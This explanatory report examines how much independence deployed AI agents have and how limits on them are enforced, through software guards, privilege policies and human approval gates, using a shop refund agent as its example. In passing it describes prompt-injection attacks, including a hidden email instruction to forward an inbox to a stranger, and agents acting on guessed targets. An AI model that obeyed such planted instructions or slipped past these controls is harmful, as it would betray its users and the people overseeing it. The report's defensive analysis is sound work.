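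Of the 31 respondents who said how they evaluated their agent's work, 74 per cent used human evaluation and 52 per cent used a model to grade the output. Respondents could choose more than one method. The figures cover tests before release as well as checks afterwards, so they don't show how many systems have a person review every answer.

The interviews suggest looser human oversight. Among teams that used a model as a judge, the model scored every final response, and low-scoring responses went to a person. Staff also reviewed a fixed share of the high-scoring responses, such as 5 per cent. This way, most responses could reach users without anyone reading them first.

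Other research supports the finding that companies rely heavily on human judgement. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025 about how they evaluate products built on language models. The practitioners' methods ranged from informal "vibe checks" to organised company processes. The researchers concluded that informal judgement is a necessary response to unpredictable models, and that companies should support it rather than try to replace it.

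### Who answered the survey

Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their professional networks and expanded from there. They distributed the survey at Berkeley events, through an online course and on social media. Their respondents are therefore probably closer to academic AI research than the average company that uses agents. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and companies with strict confidentiality rules could not take part.

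The answers are also self-reported, and nobody audited the systems. A builder knows what the design allows but may not know how the agent behaves in unusual conditions. Pan and colleagues say they are working on direct audits as follow-up. They ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

The survey's results are also ageing. Interviewees named models including Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and several newer generations have since come out. A team that limited its agent to ten steps because o3 lost track of longer tasks may have raised the limit, but a team that did so because it did not want software to pay customers without supervision has less reason to. The survey cannot show how many teams set limits for each reason.

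### What a step count leaves out

Even an agent that takes few steps may work unattended for a while, because a step can be a database lookup that takes a fraction of a second or a set of tests that takes an hour. In the survey, 66 per cent of 53 respondents said their system could take minutes or longer to respond.

Respondents may also have counted steps in different ways. The paper presents the figures as steps within a subtask, but the survey question was only about steps before user input. Some of the interviewed teams had pipelines with more than 20 subtasks, so the two counts could differ greatly.

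The number of steps also doesn't reflect what the steps do. The agent in the gym case needed only one request to cancel the other customer's booking. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which analyses 695 documented incidents, notes that agents now in use can make payments with stored credentials and that the harm they cause extends beyond their users.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the risk of agents' actions separately from their autonomy. Claude rated 998,481 tool calls, sampled from customers who build on Anthropic's models, from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Routine checks on the health of a computer system scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Anthropic treats Claude's ratings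 as useful for comparison rather than as precise measurements.

Anthropic used the same method to estimate that only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is reassuring about individual tool calls but less informative about whole tasks. If an agent makes 124 harmless lookups and then sends one email in each run, only 0.8 per cent of its calls are irreversible, but every run ends with an irreversible action.

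Anthropic found that 80 per cent of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and that 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude sometimes labelled calls as involving a person when they did not, so the true share is probably lower. But Anthropic cannot see reviews that happen later in a customer's own systems. It also cannot always tell a real action from a test.

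### Longer runs in coding

The best data on how long agents run comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic measured turns, which begin when Claude starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and that length hardly changed over several months.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and people returned from the holidays to more narrowly defined work.

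The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were only part of the cause, and that users also came to trust the tool more and gave it harder tasks. The evidence fits that explanation but does not prove it. Turn length is an imperfect measure of independence, because a faster model, or one that splits its work among subagents, can do the same job in less time.

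Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, employees of the company that makes the tool are not typical users, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience:

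| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude may act without approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

These two trends are largely compatible, because users who approve each action can reject a bad one before it happens, while those who let the agent run have to interrupt it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring, but they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The approval data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These are unusually heavy users, and less committed ones might never have come to trust the agent as much.

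Claude also limits its own independence by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while 11 per cent of stops were requests for approval. Because this restraint depends on the model, a company that switches to one that asks fewer questions gives its agent more independence without changing any setting.

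*The Shift to Agentic AI* (June 2026) reports newer figures for OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of use ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. Their total had risen by nearly 88 per cent since 7 April. People outside OpenAI used Codex far less intensively, although their use was also rising.

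The total is a poor measure of how long any one agent ran alone, because many short runs can add up to as many hours as a few long ones. It does suggest looser supervision, since one person cannot closely follow three agents at once, especially overnight.

### Differences between products

Some commercial products allow much more independence than the systems in the Berkeley survey. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents available by the end of 2025. It rated each on the five levels from the Knight essay, where the user is an operator at level 1 and only an observer at level 5.

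| Type of product | Number | Usual level | When people step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | Often after each set of actions, when the agent waits for the next message |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | Mainly before risky steps such as payments, and in some products not at all during a task |
| Business platforms | 13 | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 in use | Mostly beforehand, when staff choose the triggers and rules |

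The split in the third row matters most for companies. A person may assemble a business agent on screen, choosing each tool and rule. Once the agent is deployed, an incoming email or a database change can start it with nobody present. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 products could work this way. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, requires approval for actions by default, but its users can set up agents that start automatically and act without approval.

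These levels describe what a product permits. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve an agent's actions as a formality, its real autonomy is higher than its settings suggest.

Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the products. Four others could act on their own but had no documented way to stop them. Some business platforms could only stop all agents at once.

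The index and the Berkeley survey cover different agents, so they do not contradict each other. The index includes only products with at least level 2 autonomy, and Staufer and colleagues rated the most capable version that a customer could easily set up. They left out agents that companies build for internal use, which make up part of the Berkeley sample. They also relied on public documents and did not test the products' behavior. Only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments on the entries.

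### Where independence is growing

The evidence that agents are gaining independence is strongest in software development, but even there it is limited to the longest runs and the heaviest users. The typical Claude Code turn was not longer in early 2026 than a few months earlier. Harder tasks also receive less supervision. In Anthropic's sample of customers' tool calls, a person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. This is a difference between tasks, not a change over time, but it means supervision may fall as companies give agents harder work.

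The evidence shows high autonomy in browser agents and business platforms at one point in time. The AI Agent Index (2025) states on its website that autonomy levels are rising as companies release more agents. This is plausible, since many of the more independent products are new. But the previous edition used different criteria for choosing agents, so comparing the two editions would not show how much any kind of product had changed.

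Much less is known about customer service, finance and other office work. Software development accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Some agents that sort customer requests already scored above 6 out of 10 for autonomy, but sorting a request is much less consequential than paying a refund.

Anthropic expects other fields to follow software but is unsure whether they will do so at the same pace. A programmer can run an agent's code to see whether it works. Checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it, so learning when to leave the agent alone is slower and more expensive in those fields.

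## How limits are enforced in software

A company that can't check every refund afterwards has to restrict the agent beforehand, either in the prompt or in the software around the model. If the shop's 100-dollar cap appears only in the prompt, it is an instructed limit and works only if the model follows it. An enforced limit is code outside the model that rejects a 101-dollar refund whatever the model outputs.

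IMDA makes nearly the same distinction in its framework. With structural and rule-based controls, the software follows predefined logic to withhold a tool, make it read-only, or run the steps of a procedure in a fixed order. Prompt-layer controls are only instructions, which the model may not follow. IMDA prefers structural controls partly because prompts tend to vary from user to user, while a company can define a system-level rule once for everybody. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to describe in fixed rules, such as harmful content, which a second model may detect better. Where a company has to rely on a less dependable limit, IMDA recommends extra monitoring or human review.

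*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested an instructed procedure in a case much like the shop's. A business customer complained about a service outage, and company policy required the agent to offer a 30-day extension, then a 50 per cent service credit if the customer declined. The customer declined the extension and asked for a refund. Every agent had the policy text, but no software enforced the order of the steps.

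Across three agent designs, the credit step was recorded in 20, 14 and 20 of 30 trials. The agents issued zero, four and one refunds before the customer had declined the credit. They therefore avoided most of the expensive mistakes but often failed to follow the procedure. Software that locked the refund tool until the agent had offered the credit would have prevented any refund before that offer.

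### One refund, layer by layer

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* describes a full set of enforced limits in a deployed product for managing clients and their paperwork. A component called the Bounded Autonomy Layer sits between the model and the application. The same design would fit the shop example, where a customer wants a refund for a cracked kettle.

Before the model proposes anything, the software selects which actions to show it. An operator publishes a list of actions and can roll it back to an earlier version. For each user, code then tests every action against the application's own access rules and removes any that the user may not perform or whose test crashes. If the agent works for a trainee without authority over refunds, for example, the software never shows the model a refund action. An early version drew up each user's list once per session and missed later changes to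 users' roles, so the current version recalculates it.

Each action on the list has an action contract, a machine-checked specification of what the action needs and does:

| Part of the contract | What it specifies | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | The purpose of the action | Refund one item from one order |
| Input schema | The fields the model can fill in | Order number, item, amount, reason |
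| Permission | Who may use the action | Users with refund rights |
| Validation | Rules the inputs must satisfy | Delivered within 30 days, amount no higher than the price paid, no earlier refund |
| Execution | The company function that does the work | The shop's existing refund service |
| Result | What the model gets back | A refund number and amount, or an error |

When the model proposes to refund the kettle, the layer checks the permission again, in case it has changed since the software drew up the list. It then checks for missing fields and applies the same validation rules that the application uses when staff fill in a form. The model's list of fields comes from the same source as those rules, so they stay consistent. If the amount is missing, the layer makes no refund and sends the model an error code and the name of the missing field.

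In the deployed product, the application, not the model, chooses the workspace. It takes the workspace from the page the user has open, attaches it to every request, checks it on the server and enforces it again at the database. The shop could similarly take the customer's identity from her login. If the model then supplied another customer's order number, the lookup would find nothing.

Such mistakes do occur. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a guard for tool-using agents on simulated customer-service tasks, using five fairly small open models. The guard stopped 1,702 calls, 268 of which concerned something the customer did not own.

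The Bounded Autonomy Layer makes changes by calling the company's service, which runs its usual checks and updates the database. The layer cannot write to the database directly. At a shop, for example, refunds by staff and by the agent would go through the same code, so any rule the shop added there would apply to both.

A payment service may also fail to reply, and the agent might then try again and pay the customer twice. The guard that Sankar and colleagues built records each approved call before the tool runs, so it can block a repeat of a one-time action while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown.

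A ceiling of 100 dollars per refund would still allow fifty refunds of 90 dollars, so the shop also needs a limit on the total, tracked by software outside the model. IMDA gives the example of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises a maximum for the combined bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against that authorisation and blocks any that exceed it. The agent works with reference numbers and never receives salaries or bank details, so a hostile message can't make it reveal them. IMDA also recommends rate limits on tools, which would slow down a refund agent stuck in a loop even if each call was valid.

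The log records both what the model proposed and what the software carried out. In the Bounded Autonomy Layer, every event has a case identifier, and refusals have their own entries, which include the reason. Both engineers and auditors can use these entries. For example, ten refused attempts to open other people's orders could mean that someone is attacking the agent or that the contract has a fault.

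### Twenty-five tasks with the layers on and off

The developers tested their system on 25 tasks in a copy of the product, with realistic data that included three clients named John. They picked a small, cheap model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to choose the actions, so that nobody could credit a good result to the model's ability.

Each task ran once with every layer on and once with three layers off: permission filtering, validation, and human confirmation of sensitive jobs. The application's own permission and workspace checks stayed on in both runs, because without them the model would have had direct access to the database. So even the "unconstrained" system was fairly well protected.

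| Type of task | Tasks | Completed with layers on | Completed with layers off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action the user may not perform | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Request with details missing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ambiguous name | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Job with several steps | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Record in another workspace | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary permitted request | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Action not yet published | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **25** | **23** | **17** |

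These counts follow from the percentages in the paper. If the user had no right to perform an action, the task counted as complete when the system did not perform it. With the layers on, the system made no unsafe changes, and its two unfinished tasks left the data unchanged. With the layers off, it changed the wrong record twice, once by attaching a note to the wrong client and once by applying incorrect data to a client it had misidentified.

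The application's permission checks could not catch these two errors. If a user says "Update John's phone number" and the workspace contains John Smith, John Doe and John Williams, the user is allowed to edit all three records, each is in the right workspace, and the new number is in a valid format. A permission check establishes whether the user may change a record, but it can't determine which John the user meant. The refund agent faces the same problem when a customer has both an original kettle and a replacement on her account, because she may be entitled to return either one.

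The action contract searches for the client's name before changing anything. If it finds several matches, it returns them and waits for the user to choose. This worked in three of the four ambiguous cases. The contract also accepts a client's identification number in place of a name, so a model that already had the wrong number would presumably skip the search.

### Why the limited system completed more

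The developers attribute much of the higher completion rate to better error messages. In one task, a user asked for a new client record for Acme without giving an email address or phone number. With validation on, the error message listed both missing fields, and the model asked the user for them in its next turn. With validation off, the model received only "Failed to create client", guessed at the missing values and succeeded on its third attempt.

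The explanation is plausible, but in that family of tasks the messages only saved time, because all four tasks succeeded either way. Of the six extra completions, three involved ambiguous names, two were jobs with several steps, and one was an ordinary request that the developers say had otherwise failed because of an uninformative error. A list of three people named John is also an informative message, so the developers' explanation covers perhaps four of the six, counting the ambiguous names and the ordinary request.

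The multi-step jobs need another explanation. One such job was to create a client and then an invoice for that client. With the confirmation pause off, the model sent its actions in rapid succession, and every such job failed. The developers conclude that the pause gave the work a structure it needed. Software that waited for each step to succeed before starting the next might have done as well without a person, but they did not test that.

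People also helped the limited system by choosing between candidates or confirming plans in 8 of its 25 trials, but they never stepped in when the layers were off. The comparison is therefore partly between an agent that could ask for help and one that could not. That is a good reason to let agents ask for help, but it doesn't show that restricting a model makes the model itself more effective.

### What 25 trials can establish

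Finding no unsafe change in 25 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 per cent. If *p* is the chance of an unsafe change in each trial, the chance of seeing none in 25 is (1 − *p*)²⁵, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.11. A shop that handles thousands of refunds could not accept a rate close to 11 per cent.

The difference in safety between the two conditions is also weak evidence, because if two errors fell at random among the 50 trials, both would land in the same condition about half the time.

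The evidence for a difference in completions is stronger but still uncertain. If the 50 trials were independent samples, a gap as large as 23 against 17 would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). This slightly understates the evidence, because each task ran under both conditions. Outcomes differed on six tasks, and all six favoured the limited system, which would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time. But that calculation treats the tasks as independent, and three of the six involved ambiguous names, so those three may be little more than one finding repeated.

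The developers tested their own system, in one product, with six action contracts. They switched the three layers off together rather than one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They took their times for manual work from industry figures, so the claimed 13.5-fold speed-up over a person is a rough estimate. GPT-4o-mini was an old model by 2026, and a newer one might have asked which John the user meant.

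*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* argues that some of the limits hold by construction. If code removes an action from the list, the model cannot select it, and repeating the trial 100 times would not change the result. The paper compares repeating the trial to running the same program twice through a type checker, a tool that examines a program for certain errors.

This is a good reply for the permission filter and the workspace limit, provided that the code has no faults. But neither explains the difference in safety, because the application's own checks rejected all three forbidden requests when the filter was off, and the workspace limit was on in both conditions. Both unsafe changes were cases of mistaken identity, and the paper classes the safeguard against those as probabilistic. The argument from construction therefore doesn't cover the only kind of harm that occurred in the experiment.

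Contracts can also be wrong. One of the six lacked default values for some fields and caused five validation failures in a row until the developers corrected it. They noticed the fault because it blocked legitimate work, but a missing rule that let bad refunds through could go unnoticed for much longer.

Sankar and colleagues provide a larger test of whether limits and error messages help. They ran five models on simulated airline, retail and telecoms tasks under three conditions:

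| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No guard | 72.7% |
| Guard that only reports that a call did not run | 68.9% |
| Guard that names the broken rule and gives a hint | 70.9% |

Explaining refusals recovered part of the completion lost to the guard. Compared with a bare refusal, explanations raised completion for four of the five models and lowered it for the largest. Overall, completion with the guard and explanations did not differ significantly from completion with no guard. This supports informative errors, but it gives no reason to expect that adding limits will make an agent finish more work. A careful builder should probably expect the agent to finish slightly less.

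### Privilege policies

An action contract is specific to one application. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general control that a builder can place between almost any agent and its tools. It enforces a privilege policy, which is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its inputs. Rules that forbid take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. For example, the shop's policy could allow the refund tool only for amounts up to 100 dollars.

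A fixed policy works for a refund agent, which does the same job repeatedly, but it suits a personal assistant less well because each request needs different tools. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy for each task and revise it as the agent gathers more information. However, a hostile message that misdirects the agent might also cause the model to write an unsafe policy.

The safeguard is a mathematical comparison of the old and new policies. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a revised policy *P*′ automatically only if

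*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

that is, only if the revision allows nothing that the old policy blocked. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, makes the comparison without using a language model. Any wider policy needs approval.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The initial policy allows only a search for that email.
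2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The agent now needs tools to read emails and post messages, so the revised policy is wider and needs approval.
3. The agent learns the user's Slack name. The policy now permits messages to that name alone, which is narrower, so the change takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the policy-writing model falls for it and proposes adding the tool that sends email, the solver classes the change as wider, and the approver can refuse it.

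Progent reduced the attackers' success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second benchmark, ASB. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both.

For those headline figures, however, Shi and colleagues set the approver to accept every wider policy, to simulate a careless user. The low rates therefore show that the model usually wrote sensible rules, and do not measure the mathematical guarantee. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, attackers on AgentDojo never succeeded. Only 6 per cent of revisions needed approval, so the reviewing would not have been especially burdensome.

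Progent can't prevent harm that falls within the agent's legitimate privileges. In the shop, a rule that checks only the amount would allow a 40-dollar refund for the wrong kettle. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades a shopping agent to favour one product among several valid options. Progent also doesn't control what the agent writes to the user, and a user who approves a bad expansion of the agent's privileges can undo its protection.

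In its survey of agent defences, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people find hard to write. It also warns that hostile tool results could lead the update mechanism to relax a policy. The solver now mostly addresses the second problem, but only if someone is prepared to refuse updates that would relax the policy.

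### Rules about what has already happened

Some refund rules depend on what has already happened in the case. The shop may require the agent to look up an order before refunding it, require the customer to confirm the amount, and prohibit refunding the same order twice. Software cannot enforce any of these rules by checking only the current call.

The guard in *LEANGUARD* keeps a record of earlier events and uses it to check each proposed call. A rule can require that something happened immediately before, that it happened at least once, or that a condition has held ever since some event. A customer's confirmation counts only if it came through a trusted channel, applies to this exact action and hasn't already been used for another. The agent's own claim that the customer agreed is not enough. Sankar and colleagues wrote the guard in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical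 proofs, and proved that its decisions match the formal meaning of the rules.

Without the guard, the five models made at least 33 calls that broke the formal rules and changed a record; with it, they made none. But the formal rules covered only the parts of the written policy that software could enforce at the tool level. A language model that judged the conversations against the whole policy found a violation in 9.7 per cent of them without the guard and 6.5 per cent with the guard and its explanations. The judge makes mistakes, so these rates are approximate, but they suggest that an agent can obey every enforced rule and still break company policy, for example through what it tells the customer.

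Strict limits enforced by the same guard can block legitimate work. In a separate test of resistance to attack, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read the customer's own records and public data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, while completion of legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. Completion stayed the same in telecoms, where the legitimate tasks required no changes, so the loss came mostly from the permissions the researchers withheld.

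*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that tracks the order of an agent's actions and which messages, documents and tool results could have affected each one. One of its rules blocks a message to an outside recipient if the message depends on both untrusted text and confidential data. The rule would allow an email summarising a public document, but would block the same tool call if the agent had also read a stranger's instructions and a private file.

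Such a rule needs care in customer service, where nearly every action starts with a message from an outsider. If the shop blocked every refund influenced by untrusted text, it would pay none. It would need a narrower rule, such as requiring the amount to come from the order record rather than the customer's message. Palumbo and colleagues also state that their guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

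### From written policy to code

Somebody has to turn the shop's refund policy into rules that software can check. For *LEANGUARD*, a model drafted the rules from the benchmark's written policies, and people reviewed and corrected them. The final set had 45 rules for 43 tools. It stayed fixed, so no model took part in applying the rules while the agent was running.

Other systems still use a model when enforcing limits. *NOMOS* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that ShieldAgent uses a model to reason over rules extracted from policy documents, while GuardAgent uses one to write and run checking code for each request. VeriGuard verifies its code in advance but relies on a model to match the agent's data to the code's inputs. A matching error could cause a correct rule to be applied to the wrong data, such as the details of a different order.

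*PolicyGuard* (2026) gives the whole check to a second model. The software intercepts each call that would change a record, and the second model compares it with the policy and the conversation so far. If it blocks the call, the agent receives advice on how to fix the problem. The limit is enforced in the sense that the agent can't overrule the decision, but the decision is still a model's judgement, and a message that misleads the agent might also mislead the checker. Unlike a fixed rule, a model can interpret an ambiguous sentence such as "fine, do whatever you think". The shop could reasonably use a model to judge whether the customer agreed to a refund, and ordinary code to check the amount and the owner of the order.

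Code that a model writes in advance behaves the same way each time, but it can still get the policy wrong. *NOMOS* describes a system that generates checking code from policy documents and repairs it until it passes a set of tests. A model also generates the examples the tests are based on, and *NOMOS* notes that passing them gives assurance only about the cases they cover. If neither the policy's author nor the model thought of a customer who had already received a replacement kettle, the code could pass every test and still refund her for both kettles.

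## Human approval as a limit

At an approval gate, the harness holds back an action until a person accepts or rejects it. That person may notice problems that no rule covers. For example, a member of staff who opened the kettle case might notice the replacement in the shipping record, even if nobody had written a rule about replacements. The model can't skip the pause, so it is an enforced limit, but whether it prevents harm depends on the person.

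### Where the person comes in

| Form | When the person decides | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Before each tool call | Staff approve each lookup, message and payment |
| Approval of selected actions | Before any action that meets a set condition | Staff approve refunds above 100 dollars |
| Approval of the finished result | After the work, before it takes effect | The agent investigates and drafts a decision, and staff approve the whole case |
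| Observation with the power to interrupt | At any time, if the person chooses | Staff watch a list of live cases and can pause the agent |

Claude Code used to come close to the first form. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the coding agent asked by default before running a command or changing a file, but not before reading one. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, a case study in IMDA's framework, is more selective. A user approves file edits once per session and can approve a type of command permanently for a project. If a later command fits an approved pattern but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy asks again.

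The Singapore office of the accounting firm PwC uses the third form. Its agents draft sections of internal reports, and a specialist corrects and approves each draft before anyone relies on it. This works because a draft has no effect until someone uses it. A refund agent could work the same way if the payment waited for approval.

Observing an agent is a weaker limit than approving its actions, because an action such as a refund takes effect before anyone can interrupt it. People also interrupt for reasons other than safety. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, people had most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent).

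### When the agent should stop and ask

OpenAI proposes human intervention when an agent fails repeatedly or attempts a high-risk action. To catch repeated failure, the builder limits retries or actions, and a person takes over if the agent exceeds the limit, for example when it still can't work out what the customer wants after several attempts. High-risk actions include cancelling an order, making a payment or authorising a large refund. To identify them, OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved.

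It makes more sense to reserve human approval for actions that are both hard to undo and high-stakes than to rely on either criterion alone. IMDA counts sending a message as irreversible, so a shop that required approval for every irreversible action would have to check each reply to a customer, even though most of those replies matter little. A shop that looked only at the stakes of each action would let through any number of small payments that it could never recover.

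The failure trigger works only when the agent visibly struggles. An agent that mistakes a replacement kettle for a second purchase may issue the wrong refund without any sign of difficulty. IMDA adds a trigger for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, which could catch this kind of error. The shop might treat a second refund on one order as unusual, whatever the amount.

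### What it costs to review refunds

If the agent proposes 500 refunds a day and an employee needs two minutes to check each one, reviewing them all takes 16.7 hours, which is more than two people can do in an eight-hour day. Reviewing only the largest 10% of refunds takes 100 minutes.

The cost of leaving the other 450 unreviewed depends on how often the agent is wrong. If, for illustration, these refunds average 30 dollars and 2 per cent are mistaken, the shop wrongly pays out nine refunds a day, or 270 dollars. Checking all 450 would take 15 hours, which at 20 dollars an hour costs 300 dollars. On these assumptions, the shop is slightly better off accepting the losses.

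More generally, reviewing a refund pays for itself when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*

where *p* is the chance that the refund is wrong, *c* is the share of wrong refunds the reviewer catches, *L* is the loss from a wrong refund and *r* is the cost of the review. Two minutes at 20 dollars an hour cost about 67 cents. For a 30-dollar refund, a perfect reviewer is worth paying if more than 2.2 per cent of refunds are wrong. A reviewer who catches half the errors is worth paying only above 4.4 per cent.

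Losses on the worst days can be well above the average. If a change to the order database made the agent overlook replacements, and one in five small refunds went wrong as a result, the shop would lose 2,700 dollars a day, even though no single refund would look large. Customers who learned the threshold could also claim just below it. Checking 22 of the 450 refunds at random takes 44 minutes and guards against the database fault. If one in five refunds is wrong, the sample will include at least one bad refund on 99 per cent of days, compared with about 36 per cent at the ordinary error rate of 2 per cent.

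Requiring human approval for payments also doesn't catch refunds that the agent wrongly refuses. The agent proposes no payment in these cases, so no reviewer sees them unless the customer complains.

### The argument that approval makes an agent safe

The argument for approval is that a person will stop a harmful action before it happens. This requires four things to be true of the reviewer:

1. The reviewer sees the information that matters.
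2. The reviewer has time to examine it.
3. The reviewer can judge whether the action is right.
4. The reviewer makes that judgement each time and does not approve by habit.

All four conditions have to hold for the same action. If each held independently 90 per cent of the time, all four would hold together about 66 per cent of the time. In practice they are not independent, since a reviewer who is short of time is also more likely to approve by habit.

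In an incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An approval request showing only the delete command and the job's identifier would have looked reasonable to anyone who didn't know the right identifier, because it would have left out the important fact that the agent had guessed which job to delete.

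A longer record does not necessarily solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people verify the work of an agent that operates a computer. Verification was difficult partly because the agent's work contained built-in assumptions and because users' standards of correctness were subjective and changed. Showing people the agent's process was important but had shortcomings.

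IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that state the risk, rather than long logs. It also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what the model did. A request to approve a refund should therefore show any earlier refunds and replacements. Ordinary code should retrieve these from the order system so that the reviewer does not depend on the agent's summary.

The best evidence on whether reviewers have enough time comes from software development, where programmers submit changes as pull requests and colleagues usually review them before they are merged into the main code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers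 from January 2024 to April 2026.

To estimate the effect of AI on output, the study compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they started using AI tools, allowing for changes among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The main estimate is a 46 per cent increase at the level of use reached in April 2026. The raw average roughly doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer.

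The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review changed in the following ways:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the rise in volume | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
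| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if each reviewer had a fixed amount of attention. It doesn't prove that reviewers stopped looking, because a reviewer can read carefully and still approve without comment.

The fall in review did no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by disproportionately many bug fixes from their authors within two weeks. Automated reviewers may have caught the faults, or human review may never have prevented many of them. Some faults may also take longer to appear, and these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

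These results come from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and the review figures are simple trends with no comparison group, unlike the output figures. Still, they show how review can decline without anyone deciding to abandon it. The shop would face the same pressure if its refunds tripled during a sale while the number of staff stayed the same.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on an automated system's output. He et al. cite warnings from older automation research that people over-rely on systems when they can't keep up with what they supervise. A small recent experiment suggests that people also over-rely on systems when they are confident in their own checking.

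*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks to complete with an agent. The agent's output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes contained a silent defect, a fault that produced no obvious failure. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have revealed the fault, and some had the evidence but misread it.

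With generic checks, more time would help only if people used it to look in the right place. The refund agent's mistakes, such as paying for the wrong kettle, are mostly silent in this sense. Staff do have an easier task than the participants, since a refund case is usually shorter and simpler than a program. IMDA recommends training reviewers in an agent's typical failures and making sure they know the field. It warns that people who use agents to write software they could not write themselves may be unable to tell whether the code is robust.

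Anthropic reported in an earlier post that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. Neither figure proves that users approve requests carelessly or out of habit, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 97 per cent if 3 per cent of requests were bad.

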